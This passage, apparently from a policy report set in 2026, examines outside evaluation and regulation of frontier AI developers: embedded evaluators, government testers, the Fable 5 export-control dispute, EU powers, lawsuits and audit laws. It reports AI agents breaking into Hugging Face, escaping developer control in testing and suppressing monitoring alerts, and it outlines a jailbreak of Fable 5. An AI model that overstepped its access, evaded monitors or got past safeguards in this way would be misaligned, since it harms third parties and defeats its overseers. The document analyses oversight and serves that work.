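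This rule has some justification, since employees can be wrong and a formal statement makes the company answerable for the fact, which an anonymous remark does not. But to request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. OpenAI also selected the people Apollo could talk to, so it might easily guess who said it. After the October dismissals, an employee with something awkward to report could reasonably decide to keep quiet.

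### Is it employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. This is the best evidence that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, because it comes from one of the evaluators OpenAI chose. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", in a post quoted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

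Critics object mainly to the assessments' narrow scope and to limits on whom the assessors can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Ordinary employees can do both. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

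This last rule may limit Apollo more than the approved list does. Suppose that 5 of 500 relevant employees know about a serious problem and that Apollo interviews 20. Even if OpenAI chose the 20 at random, the chance that at least one of them knew would be about 19%. Interviewing 40 would raise it only to about 34%. An evaluator is much more likely to learn of the problem if one of the five can come and talk in private. In its October proposal, METR had asked developers for private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about redactions.

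Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. By that standard, hardly any evaluation of an AI company so far has been independent. METR's work at Anthropic would not qualify either, because it also depends on the company's consent.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce plans to follow its pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader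 and deeper access.

The point about standards is only partly convincing. Evaluators had published their minimum conditions in September and METR its detailed proposals in October, so OpenAI had standards to choose from, though none was binding. Anthropic had also shown that a developer could agree to broader terms. OpenAI's better defence is that a narrow question can produce a clearer answer. Apollo can say whether each of the four claims held up, whereas six people free to look at almost anything in a large company may come back with a collection of impressions.

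There isn't yet much evidence on which approach works better. In late November, METR's publications list included no report from the team inside Anthropic. Transluce's pilot was not due to start until December, and Apollo had not announced a start date.

METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and one on automated research on 5 November. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low. This gives Anthropic's "low" rating some of the outside support it lacked when Opus 5.5 came out in September. But METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, long before its staff had desks at Anthropic, so we can't tell from these reviews what working there has added.

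## Governments as examiners: Britain, the United States and the European Union in 2026

METR could work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because both companies agreed. A government can require access by law, fine a company that lies and take a product off the market. Its officials also answer to courts and elected politicians, while private evaluators mostly don't. But few officials know how to test a frontier model, and those who do can lose their jobs if a politician dislikes their findings or their former employer.

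### Britain: skill without legal force

The British government founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. No law requires developers to give it their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. In late 2024 it published the results of pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it had run with its American counterpart. The arrangement continued in 2026, when the institute helped attack the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

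Developers have good reasons to agree. They get free work from skilled attackers and can fix faults before criminals find them. They can also cite the testing if anyone questions the model's safety, as Anthropic did.

The institute has enough money to hire such people. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies that Britain spends roughly $80 million. The institute's early senior hires included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. People with this background know where to look for faults, though they may also have friends in the companies they test. Like METR, the institute also has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it needs their goodwill to get the next model.

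It can work fast. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it observed what AI agents did in 122 test runs. Reports of the results appeared on 4 and 5 August, the first of them ten days after the runs began. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed four weeks from the day OpenAI agreed to their questions, but their job was much more complicated.

A test of this size can reveal common behaviour but will often miss rare behaviour. If agents do something harmful in 1% of runs, a test of 122 runs has about a 71% chance of including at least one case. For behaviour as rare as the intrusions during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the chance would be about 0.5%.

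If the institute finds a serious fault, it can tell the developer and the public, but it can't stop the release. A developer that disliked the publicity could decline to send its next model. The arrangement has worked so far because the largest developers have chosen to cooperate, and nobody knows whether they would continue to if a bad result threatened an important launch.

### The American programme of June 2026

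The United States also began with voluntary testing. Since the Biden administration, OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with a small Commerce Department unit, now best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company wanted some version of this testing to become a national requirement, according to the Miami Herald.

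On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. That ability had alarmed officials since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret systems, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

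Developers of covered models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft in May had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is much longer than the four business days that the evaluator SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

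The programme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing. But the tests are classified, so a company can't read the standard in advance, and the public can't find out whether a model met it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the government has enough staff to run them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies responsible for the tests, had lost a third of its workforce under Trump, along with nearly all its senior career officials.

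The agencies had until 1 August to set all this up. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and let a few trusted organisations use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to defend computer systems. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

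The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. According to the legal journal Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this letter as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes experts who doubted that the letter was legal, because customers use these models over the internet and the export rules do not cover remote access.

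The two sides in the dispute were talking about different safeguard claims. Anthropic had said that Fable's safeguards were stronger than those of any earlier model and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats them across a range of forbidden requests. It had also said that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks, and the government objected to one of these. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised the broader worry that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models.

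The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

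If that is right, the jailbreak was real but gave an attacker almost nothing new, and it didn't contradict Anthropic's claims. Anthropic was defending its own product, but others came to similar conclusions. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* notes that the abilities in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge "by all accounts", and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Officials may have had a better reason to act than the report's findings. According to CyberScoop, the report convinced them that more dangerous jailbreaks would soon follow, a reasonable fear three days after a launch.

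Anthropic says that it, the American government, the British institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the American government had approved the release. The government then withdrew the model within days, so either different officials were applying different standards or nobody had decided how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing it.

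The second explanation is at least partly true. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it gives the attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon method would presumably have scored low on the first two criteria. But Anthropic wrote this scale, with several partners, after a dispute about its own model, so a government would be unwise to adopt it without checking whether it is too lenient.

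Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), asked who had tested the model, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic had to do to get Fable back. Anyone judging the decision would need at least these facts, and the department had published none of them.

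On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, but it's much easier to control who uses a model when there are few users. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the Amazon method. This was the main technical remedy for the government's complaint. Anthropic reports that the classifier succeeds in more than 99% of cases, but that it also blocks harmless programming work more often than before. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, which could probably carry it out, since Anthropic had named Opus 4.8 among the weaker models that could find the same vulnerabilities.

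Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, computing power and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The promises may have mattered as much as the classifier. If so, Fable 5 came back partly because Anthropic had agreed to cooperate on future models, which has little to do with whether Fable 5 was safe.

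### Who made the technical judgement?

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He insisted that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said it was CAISI's job. No other department had reviewed the letter, and he said none was required to.

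This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have thought so and still considered the underlying model too dangerous, or it might have tested the old safeguards only after the letter. A published report would settle the question, but the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing, so readers have only Anthropic's account of what CAISI concluded.

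The order to stop publishing is well supported. The *Wall Street Journal* reported it on 9 June, the day Fable came out, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed sources told the *Journal* that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. They also said the White House had made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited the *Journal* report and defended CAISI's published research, including a May evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing in November.

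The stronger claim, that CAISI had to stop work altogether, is doubtful. *What Should Be Done*, a post in the Hyperdimensional newsletter by a former White House AI adviser, says that staff were "reportedly" under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Mythos and could not even talk to other agencies. But the *Journal*'s sources said that CAISI was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies, and Anthropic describes it testing Fable that same month. The public evidence doesn't support a general halt, though there may have been a shorter or partial one.

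CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House asked Collin Burns to resign within days of his appointment. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official suggested Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The head of CAISI's parent agency has been acting director since.

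Burns's removal is the clearest sign of political capture. It came during a bitter dispute between the administration and Anthropic, his former employer, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A government could reasonably bar a former Anthropic employee from decisions about Anthropic's models, since he might well favour the company. But if experience at a disfavoured company is enough to end an appointment, there will be even fewer qualified candidates, and those who remain will know not to offend the administration.

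The evidence that the Fable order had the same cause is weaker. The administration lifted the controls fairly quickly, and *What Should Be Done* reports that OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, also appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. This looks more like general alarm about hacking than a vendetta. The former adviser thinks officials did not know what standard would make them comfortable with a release, so they kept saying no.

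He also argued that the voluntary programme was really a licensing system. Kessler's testimony gave this some support. When a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. After the events of June, companies will probably volunteer to avoid such limits.

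By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and influence, and both would help it. But the White House also wants America to lead in AI, so a tester who reports to it may hesitate to fail an American model.

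### The European Commission's new powers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the European Commission a much clearer legal position than the British or American testers have. The law has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

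The European Commission can start by demanding documents and other information from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, its AI Office can evaluate the model. It can ask for access through an API or by other means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

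The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, or supplies false or incomplete information, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The threat matters because a voluntary evaluator can do little if a developer withholds a document, while the Commission can treat a misleading reply as an offence in itself.

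The procedure also protects the developer. The Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its response before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Anthropic had no comparable hearing before it switched off Fable, though a procedure this careful could not have produced an answer in three days.

A European Commission investigation of an AI developer may take years. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. In that time, an AI developer might replace the model under investigation several times. By late November 2026, the Commission's new powers over AI developers were less than four months old, so nobody can yet judge them by their results.

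In July 2025 the Commission received a code of practice, written by independent experts, that shows developers how to comply with the law. Its safety chapter generally calls for companies with the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the law apply to companies whether or not they sign.

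The Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the events of the summer make this gap look serious. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI never released, so the Commission's powers over models might not have covered that model. The Commission also needs people who can understand what it receives. It can hire outside experts, but many of the few qualified organisations already work with the companies it would want to investigate.

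### Enforcement after the fact

After something goes wrong, a government can also investigate whether a developer's safety claims were honest. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers and can demand documents while it investigates. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency hasn't found that any of them broke the law.

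The independence of the FTC's investigation is already in doubt. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep America ahead in AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that it answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, and that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of its leaders. Ferguson oversees an investigation of the leading AI companies while helping to run an effort that depends on their success. He may keep the two jobs apart, but if the FTC closes the inquiry without publishing its evidence, outsiders will have good reason to wonder whether he did.

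California went further on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. The state claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make the company give up any profits from these practices.

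OpenAI doesn't dispute that its agents broke into Hugging Face. California still has to prove its account of why this happened and what OpenAI told the public. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that he has singled it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

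Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as only one of 80 known incidents. That figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. No court has ruled on any part of the case.

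The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the two OpenAI defendants would owe a total of $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted, for example, each person who relied on a misleading statement. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

In a lawsuit, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents, as the Commission and the FTC can. They can also question employees under oath, including those not on the company's approved list. A judge who rules on the case must give reasons publicly. But the suit began four months after the attack and may take years, and a settlement could end it without any finding. The judge won't be an expert on AI and will have to rely on witnesses chosen by the two sides.

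Bonta has political interests too, since he holds elected office and suing an unpopular company can win votes. But his state has a strong financial reason to go easy on OpenAI and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in venture capital linked to the AI industry in 2026, half of it connected with those two companies, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The suit is somewhat more credible as a sign of real concern because California depends so much on them.

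The complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, including a report in October that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude that disclosing less is safer. A legal duty to report incidents, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would give them less choice about what to disclose. But a company can report only the incidents it has noticed, and Anthropic took three months to notice its own.

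## Audits required by law: New York City's hiring rule and the new state AI laws

A legislature can also order a company to hire an outsider to look for problems it has missed. Illinois will require this of the largest AI developers from 2028, and nobody knows yet how well it will work. New York City has required yearly audits of a simpler kind of AI, hiring software, since 2023, and both academics and state officials have checked whether employers comply.

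### What New York City's law requires

Many employers use software to sort applications, rank candidates or score recorded interviews. A tool trained on past hiring decisions may reproduce the prejudices behind them. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) therefore bars employers and employment agencies from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The requirement has applied since 5 July 2023.

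The law covers software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score the same weight as a manager's interview notes doesn't need an audit.

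The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 120 of the men and 72 of the women to the next round. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

The auditor has to do this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations matter because a tool can look fair without them. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply, and the tool selects 40, 30, 30 and 40 of them, respectively. Men and women have the same selection rate, and so do white and Black applicants, but white women and Black men each have an impact ratio of 0.75. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the results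 may omit some of the smallest combinations.

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. This is a poor measure for an employer that interviews only the top 20 of 1,000 applicants, because men and women could score above the median equally often even if nearly all of the top 20 were men.

A long-standing American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 complies with it, although the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination. The law requires an audit even if the tool is perfectly fair.

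To count as independent, an auditor can't have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and can't have a financial interest in either, apart from the audit fee. There is no licence or exam for auditors. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the rules let the auditor decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can omit historical data from particular periods, as long as the published summary discloses this.

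The employer must post on its website the date of the latest audit and a summary of the results, including the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection rates and the impact ratios. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unaudited use is a separate violation. Using one tool for a year without an audit could therefore cost an employer up to $546,500.

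Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, analysed audits that employers had commissioned under the law. The weaknesses they discuss include the reliability of the data, the choice of demographic groups and the impact ratio. For example, the law doesn't require audits to cover age or disability. Both researchers work for Eticas, a firm that sells software for these audits, so they have an interest in more thorough rules, but the gaps are easy to see in the rules.

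### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) measured compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Only 18 of the 391 employers, fewer than 5%, had posted an audit, but that doesn't establish widespread violations. An employer needs no audit if it doesn't use hiring software, or if it gives the software too little weight for the law to apply. The 18 could be all the employers that used a covered tool, or only 10% of them if 180 did. Outsiders didn't know which was closer to the truth, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and doesn't have to disclose its decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

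Employers also have a reason to decide that they aren't covered. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost much more than the city's fines. An employer that suspects its tool is biased has the most reason to avoid an audit, so the published audits probably make hiring software as a whole look less biased than it is.

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in a review published in December 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases that the department had missed, according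 to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

If all 17 possible violations were real, the department had caught about 6% of them. But the state's auditors, like the students, had trouble telling which employers the law covered. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular difficulty with employers that ignored the law completely, neither disclosing their use of AI nor posting an audit.

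The Comptroller also criticised how the department handled complaints, how little it looked for violations on its own, and how it reviewed the bias audits. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations. More active enforcement would help a lot, because complaints are a bad way to find these violations. Few applicants know that software rejected them, let alone whether anyone had audited it.

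One check that did work was a separate public body with the power to examine the enforcer. It found that the enforcer was failing, though its report came almost two and a half years after the rules took effect.

### Illinois requires the audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and it went further by requiring them to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits become compulsory a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

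The Illinois law largely avoids the worst fault of the New York City rule, which is that an employer can quietly decide its hiring software isn't covered. A company that trains a frontier model can't easily do the same, because training takes enormous computing power and the company usually advertises the result. California's earlier frontier law, SB 53, on which Illinois partly modelled its own, applies its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over $10^{26}$ computing operations. Only a few companies are anywhere near that size, so an official who finds no audit on file will know which ones to contact.

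Illinois also gives auditors more access. According to DLA Piper's (2026) summary of the law, the auditor must have appropriate experience and must receive all the materials it needs, in return for following the developer's security and confidentiality rules. If the auditor uses this legal right to internal records, a yearly audit could reach roughly the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels.

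But the developer still picks the auditor. A compliance audit mainly checks procedural claims, so a developer could pass by following a weak plan. Similarly, an employer can satisfy the New York City law by measuring a bias and doing nothing about it.

A yearly audit is also slow for an industry that can release new models weeks apart. An auditor who visits each January could find a problem from the previous spring, but by then the model responsible may be two generations old.

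New York State's RAISE Act, which also starts on 1 January 2027, doesn't require audits. Like the Illinois law, it makes large frontier developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the audit requirement as a notable difference between Illinois and the other two states. New York officials will depend largely on what developers choose to disclose, as the city's inspectors depended on what employers chose to post.

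### California registers the auditors

California took almost the opposite approach to Illinois. On 9 September 2026 it enacted two laws about who may audit AI, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

AB 1405 creates a public registry, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI system's compliance with California law without registering. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to describe their methods and the basis for any claims about their accuracy. Auditors can't evaluate their own work or audit a client in which they have an interest that would reasonably impair their judgement. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available to them. This disclosure rule would have been useful in New York City, where readers of an audit often can't tell how closely the auditor examined the tool.

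Registration is much weaker than a licence. Auditors submit information and pay a fee without having to pass a test, and the state must post a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards automatically satisfy most of the independence and reporting rules. This may bring in experienced auditors quickly, but experience with company accounts doesn't show that someone can find a hidden objective in a language model.

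Legislators also weakened an important safeguard in AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for a client such as OpenAI can apply as soon as the audit ends.

The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem. The agency may investigate when it receives a report of misconduct. The law protects an auditor's employees who report it, and they are far more likely to know about bad work than a rejected job applicant is to know that hiring software is faulty. Still, this system also relies on complaints. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier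 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure is as much as CAISI's yearly allocation.

The other law, SB 813, lets auditors apply for the title of "independent verification organization", or IVO, which goes to those with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria and the procedures for revoking the title. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge clients market rates but can't accept a payment that depends on the result. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework "voluntary" and "flexible".

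A developer might volunteer for an audit because one that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive, if someone sues the developer over harm from its AI. The incentive is modest, which is sensible because a stronger one would let a developer protect itself from lawsuits by getting a lenient audit.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish its own standards for assessing AI systems, including advanced standards well beyond legal minimums, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final version has no commission and focuses on the verifiers' qualifications. An IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any developer. Under AB 1405, too, the audit report goes to the client,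 whereas a job applicant in New York City can read the numbers if an audit exists.

| Law | Who it covers | Who approves auditors | What becomes public | Penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use covered hiring tools | Nobody; auditors must meet an independence test | Summary of each audit, with impact ratios | Up to $500, then $500–1,500 for each further violation | July 2023 |
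| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Developer chooses an auditor that meets the law's conditions | Developer's safety practices | Fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | Auditors that want the state's title | Government Operations Agency | Criteria for the title | Suspension or loss of the title | January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 |
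| California, AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law | Nobody; auditors register with the same agency | Auditor's details and methods | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement | January 2029 |
| New York State, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No audit required | Developer's safety practices | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | January 2027 |

In Illinois, a developer could soon face a compulsory audit by a firm that no state has approved. California maintains a list of approved verifiers, but developers don't have to use them. The two approaches would work better together. Virginia has so far only told its officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) is feasible.

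### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the US Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would combine them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would sort frontier model developers by size and require two different kinds of audit.

A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. It would choose the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the findings. The auditor would get timely access to the records, staff and systems it needed, although the developer could require it to work on site and restrict note-taking. The developer would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Penalties for violations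 could reach $1 million a day.

A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the safety framework was good enough, which is a much harder question. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the government at the same time. If the IVO decided a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

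These rules would fix several weaknesses in the 2026 arrangements. Under them, OpenAI could not have kept an IVO from talking to relevant staff just because those staff weren't on an approved list. The assessments would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. And the bill would be legally binding, unlike the White House Accord.

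The IVO's standard would be difficult to apply, however. The bill considers protection adequate if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to compare, say, faster medical research with a small chance of a cyberattack that kills thousands of people. No test produces a number for that comparison, and two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

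The bill has not become law, and Trahan and Obernolte, who wrote it, may no longer agree on it. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits, and Trahan's summary listed the Illinois law among the bill's targets. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stronger state laws stand, but there was no full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

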